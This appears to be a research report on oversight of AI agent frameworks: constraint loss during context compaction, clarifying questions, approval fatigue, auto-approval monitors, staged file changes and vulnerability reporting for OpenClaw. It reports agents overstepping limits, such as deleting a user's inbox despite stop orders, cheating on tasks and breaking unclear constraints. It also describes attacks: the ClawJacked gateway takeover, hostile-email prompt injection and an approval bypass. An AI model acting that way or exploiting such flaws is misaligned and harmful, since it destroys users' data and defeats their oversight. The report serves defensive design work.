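How often rules disappear depends heavily on the test. Wang and colleagues also inserted rules into long conversations, many of them assembled from separate ones, and found that summaries kept only 17% of the rules on average. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions. The 81% figure is probably closer to what a programmer would experience, because those instructions were part of the work rather than planted in unrelated text.

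The 19% loss was uneven across types of instruction. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information it needs to continue the task, which doesn't include what is off limits. An agent can also recover a lost feature request by rereading its half-finished code, whereas an instruction like "don't touch the contracts" may exist only in the chat.

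The loss also grows with repeated summaries. In a separate experiment with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, Salle and colleagues gave agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth about two, even though the framework's prompt included a specific instruction to preserve constraints. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.7. The agents that cheated had started cheating before the first compaction, so this experiment does not show that losing the rules caused it.

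Ordinary performance tests can miss all of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored almost the same whether compaction happened early or late, so a maintainer who checks only whether tasks get finished could conclude that a new compaction method is harmless. An outside researcher could add a test that plants a rule, forces a compaction and checks whether the rule is still there.

Where the framework stores a rule also affects whether the agent follows it after compaction. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the same rule in different places. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds general instructions and which many frameworks do not compact. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message, 45 when it was in a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. The memory figure applies to notes that the framework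 compacts with everything else. A rule in OpenClaw's long-term memory file is safer from compaction because the framework adds the file to the context separately, unless the file is long enough for the framework to cut.

Chen's tight word limits made the losses worse. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, the share of summaries that kept the rule rose from 23% to 88%. The model that wrote the summary also mattered. In a small test, the model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when working from its own summary and in 53% when working from one by DeepSeek. A framework that uses a cheaper model to write its summaries could therefore make a careful agent less safe.

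### When agents ask

Besides losing information to compaction, an agent may lack details that the user never gave, and then it has to ask for them. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested this situation with OpenHands on 500 real software bugs. They used GPT-4o to shorten each bug report so that important details were missing. Agents worked from the full report, from the short one, or from the short one with a chance to question a simulated user, which was another copy of GPT-4o that answered only from the full report.

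When the prompt required agents to ask questions, every model fixed significantly more bugs than it did from the short report alone, with a relative gain of up to 74%. The agents still did worse than they did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-report performance, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

A second experiment tested whether agents could tell when they needed to ask questions. Agents received a full or short report and one of three prompts that encouraged questions to different degrees. With the prompt that encouraged questions most, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 82% of the short reports and 3% of the full ones, while Llama asked on nearly all reports of both kinds. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. These models are now old, and the simulated user was more patient and better informed than many real users. The experiment is still useful because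 it tests whether agents notice missing information separately from whether they use the answers well.

An answer can also come too late to help an agent. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed information from 84 tasks in *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long jobs with missing details, and supplied it at set points during the run. On one group of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three tries 40% of the time. The success rate was 78% when they learned the goal 10% of the way through, nearly as good as having it from the start, and 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped.

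Supplying missing information about inputs, such as which file to use, helped until about halfway through a task. Some of these results come from very few tasks. In the paper's programming tasks, learning a missing constraint helped even near the end, which contradicts the abstract's claim that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

When Gulati and colleagues let three models decide whether to ask clarifying questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through, and Claude asked halfway through. With the file request, an agent that waited until halfway through would ask what "old" means after deleting half the files.

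*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these experiments, with five recent models in each of four frameworks, including Codex and OpenClaw. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and each of the others made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The changes affected tool descriptions and tool results as well as the request. Across 20,160 runs, they checked separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the rules in the complete version.

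| Version of the task | Finished | Kept the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 99% | 77% |
| Goal ambiguous | 26% | 94% | 25% |
| Goal missing | 14% | 93% | 13% |
| Context ambiguous | 30% | 92% | 28% |
| Context missing | 21% | 92% | 19% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72% | 47% | 34% |
| Constraints missing | 78% | 5% | 0% |

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly left the work unfinished, which the user will notice, but unclear constraints led to finished work that broke the rules, which is harder to spot. The zero in the last row overstates the problem, because an agent could hardly obey a rule it was never given. The row for ambiguous constraints is a fairer test, and agents broke the rules in more than half of those runs.

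The agents' questions went unanswered in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of full answers by substituting results from the complete version of the tasks. Success would have risen by 24 points for tasks with a missing goal, but by only about 3 points for those with ambiguous or missing constraints. Agents rarely asked about constraints, presumably because they could carry on without them.

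The framework affected how often agents asked. In NullClaw, they asked in 27% of the incomplete tasks, compared with 9% to 11% in the other three frameworks. But switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's success rate by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points.

### Remedies and their costs

A framework can make it easier for the model to ask the user questions by giving it a tool for asking and prompting it to use the tool before it changes anything. Gulati and colleagues' results suggest asking about the goal at the start, while questions about inputs can wait until the agent has explored its environment. Each question takes the user's time, and an agent that runs overnight may wait hours for an answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions per task when required to ask, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked four and got nearly as much information by reading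 the code first.

Showing a plan helps even when the model has noticed no ambiguity. If the plan lists 1,900 files and the user expected 50, the user can see that something is wrong. After the incident, Yue's agent saved a rule to its memory file requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. The framework would also have to enforce that rule by refusing any deletion not in the approved plan. Reviewing a plan takes attention, and few people will read 1,900 file names. Neither *Ambig-SWE* nor *AM-Bench* tested plans, so it is uncertain how many mistakes users would catch.

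A framework can protect constraints from compaction by keeping them in a separate list and adding them back after each summary. Wang and colleagues used a small model to copy any constraints in each user message into such a list. The list held 90% to 95% of the constraints they had planted. With the list, a model chose the permitted option in 93% to 96% of two-option test questions. Without it, the figure was about 54%, close to chance. Processing the messages took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of conversation.

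Chen's version copied the rule word for word, used about 47 tokens, and eliminated violations in the tests without an attacker. Agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. But this works only for rules that someone can quote. A list of rules also needs upkeep, because the user may have withdrawn some of them, and the user should be able to see and edit it.

A framework can also turn a constraint into a permission policy. For the instruction "ask me first", the framework would hold every deletion until the user approved it, even if the summary had omitted the instruction. Such a policy would have prevented Yue's agent from emptying her inbox, provided it covered the command line the agent was using. The drawbacks are extra prompts and the work of covering every route to a deletion. The meaning of "old" would also remain ambiguous under such a policy.

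At the end of the run, the framework can check the result against the user's original words, which it should save at the start rather than take from a summary. Code can compare the deleted files with the approved list using very little compute. A second model can judge vaguer matters, such as whether the folder is tidier, but it takes more compute and may misinterpret the request in the same way as the first. Since the check comes after any damage, it is most useful when the user can still undo the action.

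### The same request with the remedies in place

The user types "Clean up old files, but ask me first." The framework saves those words in the constraint list and sets a policy that holds every deletion until the user approves it. The model can still read anything in the folder while it waits.

The agent lists a few files and asks, "Should I go by when you last opened a file, and how far back?" The user answers, "Not opened for two years, and leave the contracts alone." The framework adds both points to the list and makes the contracts folder read-only. The note about exports is still in the agent's memory but cannot override the policy.

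Partway through the 4,000 files, compaction produces the same poor summary as before, "Task: delete old files." The framework appends the constraint list, so the user's conditions are back in the model's context. When the main agent gives the Archive subfolder to a second agent, the framework passes on the list and the policy. The second agent can suggest deletions but not carry them out.

The agent then presents a plan to move 640 files to a holding folder for 30 days, grouped by subfolder with the largest groups first. The user notices 12 tax records and removes them from the plan. The framework permits only the remaining 628 moves, then confirms that those files and no others moved.

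This took the user one answer and a few minutes of reading. The procedure also protects against some failures of the individual remedies. If the small model had missed "ask me first" when it made the list, the user could have added the policy by hand, and the framework would still have held the deletions. If the agent had not asked about "old", the user could have noticed when reading the plan. For temporary files that anyone could recreate, the whole procedure would be more trouble than it is worth, and a holding folder alone would probably be enough.

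### What a framework cannot repair

A tool for asking questions doesn't help if the model doesn't recognize when it needs to ask. Prompts that encourage asking help some models, but Qwen 3 Coder ignored all three levels of encouragement. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. They propose training models to learn when and how to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to make up missing details for a tool call. If a framework requires a field such as "age limit for old files", the model may therefore fill it with a confident guess.

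*Asking What Matters* (2026) measures which kinds of missing information most affect success on programming tasks and uses the results to teach a model what to ask. Most outside contributors to a framework can't retrain the model, but they can show the user, in the plan, what the model has guessed about the goal. This helps if the user reads the plan and recognises a wrong guess.

Users may also be unable to answer an agent's questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, one DeepSeek model often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the bug would not have known. Someone who has never thought about which files they need may reply "whatever you think is best", and then they have no settled intention for the framework to preserve. The framework can show the user examples, such as ten files, and ask whether to keep or remove each one, or it can hold the files for a month while the user decides.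 The user may still not realize they needed one of the files until after the month has passed.

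## Designing human oversight that people will use

Most of these safeguards work only if a person reads a plan, answers a question or refuses a deletion. Oversight is that person's practical ability to see, stop, correct and undo what an agent does. A framework can have all the features needed for oversight and still provide little of it if it sends so many requests that the user stops reading them.

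### Which actions to ask about

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and many develop approval fatigue, meaning that over time they stop paying close attention to them. Many users also turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

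The 93% acceptance rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If 99% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will accept 99% of them, and Anthropic does not say how many of the accepted requests users should have refused. Some of the rise in automatic approval may come from users changing a default they never liked. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical details or corrections (32%), so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how much harm users prevented.

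These figures come from one company's product, which people use mostly for programming, and Anthropic warns that they may not apply to other products. They may apply poorly to an open-source framework such as OpenClaw, which has very different defaults and typical uses.

Independent evidence supports this, but it is self-reported. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

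Users might catch more harmful actions if the framework asks for approval less often. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent takes 300 actions in a day, 3 of which would do harm. If the framework asks about all 300, the user gets tired and recognises only 30% of the harmful ones, so they catch 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 on average. If it asks about only 15, including 2 of the harmful ones, the user has time to think and recognises 90% of those, so they catch 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 on average, twice as many.

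The advantage disappears if the framework picks the wrong 15. If only one harmful action is among them, the user catches 0.9, the same as before. If none are, the user catches nothing, and asking about everything would have been better. At these detection rates, the selection has to include more than a third of the harmful actions for the user to catch more than they would if asked about everything. The calculation also treats all harms as equal, although missing one deleted contract may matter more than catching two deleted temporary files.

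*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires. In the model, asking the reviewer more often makes the agent less safe beyond some point. The result isn't based on observations of real people, so maintainers can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones and forbidding some outright. Whether the user can undo an action is a good guide to which group it belongs in. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent making 300 calls a day would make two or three irreversible ones, and a framework could ask about each of them without interrupting the user too often. However, a model classified the calls, and nearly half of them were for software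 engineering. An agent that sends email would probably take many more irreversible actions.

### Who decides about the rest

If the framework asks the user about 15 actions, a fixed rule or a second model has to decide the other 285. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared these options in an experiment with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

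One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model allowed 8 actions and sent 10 to the person to decide. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Person decides everything | Model filters first | Person writes rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
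| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group that wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that decided everything, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 32 points. The difference between the rules group and the model-filtered group was less certain. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended, but the original sample alone gave a similar result.

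The rules group did worse mainly because its members put off their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. The few "never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions, but also 11 that the task needed. The experiment therefore shows that many people won't write firm rules, but it is weak evidence against the rules themselves.

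The model asked the person to approve all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task needed. People approved 46% of the unrequested ones, so the protection failed when people reviewed the actions, not when the model chose which ones to send them. Some of those approvals were reasonable, since most people would not mind an agent phoning the airport to confirm their flight.

This result also casts doubt on the invented example, which assumes that detection rises from 30% to 90%. In the experiment, reducing the requests from 18 to 10 did not make people any better at refusing. But 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the participants had nothing real to lose, so the experiment can't show what happens with 300.

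Claude Code's auto mode goes further and lets a second model make most decisions alone. Actions that only read data, and edits inside the project folder, go ahead without review. The second model checks everything else, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It isn't shown the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or tool results, which might contain hostile text. A fast check flags doubtful actions, and the model then reasons about those more carefully.

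Anthropic tested this on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, where the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, it let 17% through. At those rates, the system would block about one harmless action in the invented day and miss half a harmful one, on average. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

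In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded the user had agreed to it. Anthropic considers auto mode a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve everything, but arguably worse for those who check each action carefully.

Codex's reviewer agent does a similar job, and OpenClaw users can get the same protection by letting Codex run the loop for OpenAI's models.

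A fixed rule, such as "don't touch the contracts folder", is the most dependable choice when the answer never changes, because it applies the same way every time and doesn't rely on a judgment about consent that could be wrong. A second model can check whether an action fits the request, though this adds some delay and expense. But only the user knows whether they still want a particular file, so they have to make decisions of that kind.

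### What the person sees

Many approval requests show a command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, or of flaws that would let them. In 31 of these, the approval request did not give the user enough information to decide. A request to run a setup script, for instance, names the script but not the files it will change.

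A poor approval request for the folder of old files would show the command that moves them. A better one would read, "Move 628 files you haven't opened for two years to a holding folder. You can restore them until 6 November." It would also list any file that doesn't fit the user's description, and it would not imply that approving is the normal answer.

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can undo an action, and how, with a stronger warning if they can't. In their survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% at unexpected requests. A request that makes these features obvious would build on habits people already have. Adding more text could make people check less carefully, since 42% said they sometimes skipped the agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, tiredness or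 too much information.

The buttons users are given for answering an agent's requests also matter. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. He could not tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had meant to set. They suggest separate answers for "not this action" and "don't pursue this result at all". A framework can enforce the broader refusal if it concerns something specific, for example by making a folder read-only. Otherwise the refusal is only another instruction for the model to interpret.

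### How long a permission lasts

A permission can cover one action, one task, one session or all future use. Longer permissions reduce the number of approval requests, but they also apply to situations the user never considered. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user wanted to change one word in one file, and Codex offered to stop asking about every later command of the same type, which would have covered edits to any other file.

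A permission tied to a task and a folder is usually a better default. It would have prevented the earlier problem in which an agent saved a single approval as "User lets me delete exports." Similarly, when someone turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends very broad permissions, such as running any shell command, and keeps narrow ones.

Some frameworks might try to learn permissions from a user's past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may only show that the user was tired or in a hurry. Yan proposes a safer version in which the framework detects a pattern, such as repeated messages to the same person, and suggests a narrow rule for the user to confirm.

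Users also need to be able to withdraw a permission while a task is running. That works only if the framework checks the current permissions before every action instead of loading them once at the start. Some sandboxes make this difficult. When Docker, a common system for running software in containers, starts a container, it sets which folders the agent can reach, and changing them means creating a new container.

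When a user withdraws permission, the framework has to cancel queued actions, end or restrict running commands, and apply the change to every agent working on the task. Checking before each action is not enough, because the agent may have already started a long command or handed work to a second agent. If the model has already read a file, the framework can remove the text from the context but can't undo the earlier read. A researcher can test all this with a scripted model that requests the same action before and after the user withdraws permission.

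### Stopping and pausing

Summer Yue's typed orders to stop may have failed because OpenClaw treated them as ordinary chat. A stop command is dependable only if the framework's own code recognises and handles it before it joins the model's queue.

That code should refuse any new tool call from the run, end commands still running, and stop any other agents and scheduled jobs that belong to the task. It should then tell the user what the agent had finished. If the agent had moved 300 of the 628 files, the user needs a list of those 300 to finish the job or reverse it. None of these steps requires the model's cooperation.

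A framework can also stop an agent automatically. In auto mode, Claude Code stops the model and asks the user what to do after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If the agent is running from a script with no user to ask, the program ends. The rule is simple to copy, and it limits how long an agent can keep attempting actions its user would probably refuse.

Pausing is better when the work is fine but the agent needs an answer from someone who is away. The framework saves the context, the completed actions, the exact action awaiting approval and the current permissions. It can then shut down and resume from the same point hours later.

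When an agent restarts after a pause, the framework must not repeat completed actions, or it might send the same email twice. It should check whether the file or message awaiting a decision has changed, and ask again if it has. If the user narrowed a permission during the pause, the new limit should apply instead of the saved one. A pause should also hold other actions from the same step. Khan found that some frameworks let them continue.

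Designers have to decide what happens if the user never answers. When a program tries to open a protected file in YoloFS, Zhong and colleagues' file system, it waits for the user to decide. If the user takes too long, the system refuses access. Refusing seems the right default for irreversible actions.

### Undoing changes to files

YoloFS is a response to 290 reports the researchers collected, which date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 agents. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. Agents had overwritten work, wiped drives and exposed passwords. Among the harm and attack reports where the researchers could tell, 40% involved damage that users could not fully repair, and in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of all 290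 reports.

In public reports of such accidents, users often notice the damage too late to repair it. These reports can't show how often accidents happen, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a routine job that went well.

YoloFS therefore stages changes, holding them apart from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent sees the folder as if its edits and deletions had taken effect, while the originals stay unchanged. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and lists the files that changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state if it notices a mistake. The agent can't accept its own changes. At the end, the user reviews all remaining changes and accepts them, discards them or leaves them for later.

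Staging can't undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS also has access rules for each file or folder. A rule can allow access, require the user's approval, permit only reading, or deny access. Users can change these rules while the agent works, and a change applies the next time a program tries to open the file.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, no damage reached the real files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal result and left it for the user's final review.

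The researchers did not test whether real users would notice those three problems. A user shown a list of several hundred changes might accept it as quickly as they approve commands. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easier to spot.

On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS cut the average number of approval requests per task from 0.9 to 0.4. Codex also averaged 0.4 and succeeded every time, so the advantage of YoloFS over Codex is that users can see and reverse changes, not that they face fewer requests. A script approved every request, so these tests don't measure how well people decide.

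Performance is unlikely to be an obstacle. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS added only 3.5 seconds, to save more than 100,000 files at the end. But it works only on Linux and doesn't cover anything besides files. A framework could apply the same idea to email by moving deleted messages to a recoverable folder and holding outgoing ones for ten minutes. Payments and public posts are harder to take back, so they still need approval beforehand.

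### What to record

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% of respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent did, and 46% wanted to see which resources it had accessed. A useful record includes the request as the user saw it, the user's answer, the action's actual effect and how to undo it. YoloFS records file changes, blocked file accesses and changes to the rules, so a user can see what the agent tried to do as well as what it did.

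The record should also show whether a person, a standing rule or a second model gave each approval. If the log entry is only "approved", nobody can later tell whether the user made a poor decision or never saw the request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* hypothesizes that people review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. Recording how long each answer took would help researchers test this. Because such data reveals how someone works, it should stay on the user's machine unless they agree to share it.

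### Should agents interrupt less?

The best argument for interrupting people less is that those interrupted too often turn off their protection. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding agent Cursor who disabled its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Interruptions also take time. People in Yan's experiment who decided on every action took about eight seconds per action, so at that pace 300 requests a day would take 40 minutes.

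However, a user who never sees a request can't refuse it, and may not learn that the framework allowed something harmful. Requests also teach people what their agent does, which matters most for new users. In the survey, 22% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. User satisfaction won't reveal whether a framework is choosing the wrong requests to show. Participants in all three of Yan's groups felt similarly in control, even though the group that wrote rules had weaker protection.

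There is a stronger case for interrupting users less when they can easily undo the result, as with most edits to staged or version-controlled files. A framework should keep requiring approval for permanent deletions, payments, messages to other people and access to passwords until there is better evidence that a filter catches the harmful cases.

Researchers could gather that evidence with volunteers who agree to see occasional fake approval requests during their normal work. Each fake would propose something the user clearly didn't want, and approving it would do nothing. One group would receive requests about every action and another about only the riskiest 5%. After a few weeks, researchers could replace the invented 30% and 90% with the share of fakes that each group refused.

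## Reporting vulnerabilities and unsafe defaults

Suppose a researcher tests OpenClaw on a practice mailbox, and the agent deletes a message in two experiments. In the first, the researcher's policy forbids deletion, but the delete tool has two names and the framework checks the policy against only one of them. In the second, the policy has no rule about deletion, and the agent deletes the message with a shell command that OpenClaw runs without requiring approval. A user would lose the same email either way, but the maintainers would probably fix the first problem as a vulnerability and close a report of the second as invalid.

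A project generally counts a finding as a vulnerability only if someone gets past a protection the project has promised. Only the first experiment did this, but the problem in the second could affect more people because it occurs with the default settings. Both are worth reporting, though through different channels.

### Checking the finding against the trust model

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* lists the boundaries it recognises, which include the gateway login, tool policies, the sandbox and command approvals. Its long list of exclusions includes gateways that the owner has exposed to the public internet, people who distrust each other but share a gateway, and harm from a plugin the owner chose to install.

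Anyone who can edit the agent's memory files also counts as trusted, so a report is out of scope if it shows only that the agent read a false note an attacker had put in memory. The benefits-office experiment by Hossain and colleagues started from such a note. For a similar result to be in scope for OpenClaw, a researcher would have to show how an outsider could get past a boundary and plant the note.

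Maintainers have sometimes accepted reports that seem to fall under an exclusion. GitLab lists an OpenClaw flaw from February 2026 that let someone already logged in to the gateway reach files outside the folder for session records. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026) includes a flaw that exists only under an unusual setting, where the user has added the "sort" command to a list of safe commands. An option of "sort" starts another program, which could then run without the usual approval.

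### From a reproduction to a published advisory

The next step is to reproduce the problem on the latest release, starting from a fresh installation and changing only what the test needs. OpenClaw changes so quickly that a flaw from two weeks ago may already be gone. For the bug with two names, the only change is the rule against deletion. The report should state that change, because the dispute over *Agents of Chaos* was about unusual settings. A scripted stand-in for the model lets a maintainer repeat the test in seconds.

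For the fastest handling, OpenClaw asks reporters to provide:

- the file, function and lines at fault, and the exact version tested
- steps that reproduce the problem on the latest release or the current code
- the harm they demonstrated and the boundary it crosses
- a statement that the attack does not depend on hostile users sharing one gateway
- the reason none of the exclusions applies

In the example, the sentence about the boundary could read, "The tool policy forbids deletion, but a call using the tool's second name deletes the message." A maintainer can check that quickly. The researcher should also search the published advisories, because OpenClaw may close a duplicate in favour of the earliest good report.

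Researchers report a vulnerability through GitHub's private form in the repository that holds the faulty code. Only the reporter and the maintainers can see the draft advisory this creates. Any fix should stay in the advisory too, because a public pull request would show attackers the vulnerability before users could update. The fix should include a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

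OpenClaw gives low priority to reports that don't suggest a fix. Its trust page, a public statement of its security plans, explains that automated scanners flag theoretical problems and that people who have to propose a fix are more likely to understand the issue. But someone may be able to demonstrate a real failure without knowing how to fix it. Steinberger seems to allow for this, since he wrote on OpenClaw's blog that he prefers a rough report with a real reproduction to a polished but unsupported one.

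The trust page sets targets of 7 days to fix a critical-severity flaw, 30 days for high severity and 90 days for medium. OpenClaw also promises an update at least every 14 days, credit for the reporter, and no legal action over good-faith research. The reporter and maintainers then agree on when to publish, normally once a fixed release is out. A company that sells the software may have a legal duty to report a flaw that attackers are already using. If the maintainers never reply, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help reach them.

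### A report that OpenClaw fixed in a day

In February 2026, Oasis Security (2026) described a flaw that let any website take over an OpenClaw agent on a visitor's computer. OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections only from the user's own machine and required a password. But a script on a web page runs in the user's browser, which is on that machine, and browsers do not block this kind of connection.

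The script could then guess passwords hundreds of times a second, because the gateway's limit on attempts did not apply to local connections. After a correct guess, the script registered itself as a trusted device. The gateway approved the registration without asking the user, because the connection was local, and this gave the attacker full control of the agent.

OpenClaw released a fix less than 24 hours after the private report, according to The Hacker News' *ClawJacked Flaw Lets Malicious Sites Hijack Local OpenClaw AI Agents via WebSocket* (2026). The flaw clearly crossed a security boundary, because it let a stranger get past the login. Oasis Security also ruled out the usual grounds for rejecting a report by showing that the attack needed no plugin and worked on a gateway "running exactly as documented". The danger depended on the strength of the password. At 500 guesses a second,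 a script could try 100,000 common passwords in just over three minutes, but it would have no realistic chance of guessing a long random one.

### Where to raise an unsafe default

The researcher needs to report the second experiment, with the shell command, another way because OpenClaw excludes any report that claims only that commands run on the host while the sandbox is off.

ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a user's test, shows how easily people mistake a default for a vulnerability. With the sandbox off, the agent read, changed and deleted files outside its working folder. The summary calls this a critical vulnerability, but under OpenClaw's rules it is documented behaviour, and its audit command had already warned the user that the sandbox was off. A private report would probably have been rejected quickly. A public issue would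 at least have started the right discussion, by arguing that the default should change because many users would not expect this behaviour.

The trust page offers some support for such an argument. It describes a security programme much wider than the vulnerability policy, in which "Nothing is out of scope". The programme counts overly permissive settings as a risk and lists explicit approval for sensitive actions among its goals. A researcher could cite that goal in a public issue about deletion, or propose an addition to the project's threat model through a pull request. Either should include figures for the losses a stricter default would prevent and the extra approval prompts it would cause.

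The trust page also contains a mistake worth reporting. It states that OpenClaw by default blocks any command not on an approved list and asks the user about it. According to the framework's September 2026 documentation, the default is to run commands without approval. The trust page is undated and may describe an older version, but a user who relied on it would wrongly expect to be asked before an unlisted command runs.

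The table shows where some other findings would probably belong under OpenClaw's rules.

| Finding | Boundary crossed | Where to raise it |
|---|---|---|
| A command escapes the sandbox | Sandbox | Private report |
| A hostile email gets the agent to use a tool that the policy forbids | Tool policy | Private report |
| A hostile email gets the agent to misuse a tool that the policy allows | None | Public issue or the threat model |
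| The agent misreads "tidy my inbox" and deletes a contract | None | Public issue about the default |
| Two permitted settings together let strangers in | Disputed | Private report first, because attackers could use it |

### Twelve reports a day

OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories from 10 January to 30 April 2026, about 12 a day, according to figures Steinberger published. The maintainers published 535 of them (41%) and closed 746 as invalid (57%). The invalid reports included complaints that the agent runs commands, that plugins execute code, and that an attacker who already has the owner's access token can do damage.

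If a first reading takes half an hour, 12 reports a day take six hours before anyone fixes anything. Most of the maintainers have other jobs, so they have good reason to look for quick grounds to close a report, such as a missing version number, and a careful report can wait behind a dozen poor ones.

An exaggerated severity rating makes this worse for the reporter. The maintainers published 14 of the 109 reports rated critical and closed the other 95 (87%) as invalid, compared with 54% of all other reports. An outsider who calls a moderate problem critical therefore puts it in the group that maintainers have most reason to distrust. The 87% may overstate the difference, though. If maintainers lower the ratings of real flaws before publishing them but don't change the ratings of invalid reports, the share of invalid reports in the critical group rises.

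Language models probably cause some of the exaggeration. The security firm Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* that models rate everything as critical unless someone gives them a project's own criteria, and that documents describing a project's threat model greatly reduced false alarms.

Other projects have the same problem. In January 2026, curl, a widely used data transfer program, closed its bug bounty after a flood of technical-sounding reports that contained nothing exploitable. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, called the flood "death by a thousand slops". Ending payments removes one motive for sending poor reports, but it may not be enough. OpenClaw received 12 reports a day without a bounty programme, although its trust page allows for occasional rewards. Steinberger thinks researchers want the credit, because publishing a flaw in such a well-known project helps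 their careers.

### How many rejected reports were right?

The maintainers decided for themselves which reports were invalid. Outsiders cannot easily check those decisions, because the rejected reports are private.

The best independent study, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), examined 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April, apparently all that were published in that period. About half concerned the gateway or the connections to chat services. Many of the chat flaws arose because OpenClaw recognised approved senders by details that senders could change, such as a display name. This suggests that many accepted reports pointed to real weaknesses in the design, but the study does not cover the 746 reports that the maintainers rejected.

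Suwansathit and colleagues also found three flaws, each rated moderate or high on its own, that together let an attacker run commands on the host without logging in. Maintainers who judge reports one at a time could easily miss such a combination, so a reporter should mention any published flaw that would make the new one worse.

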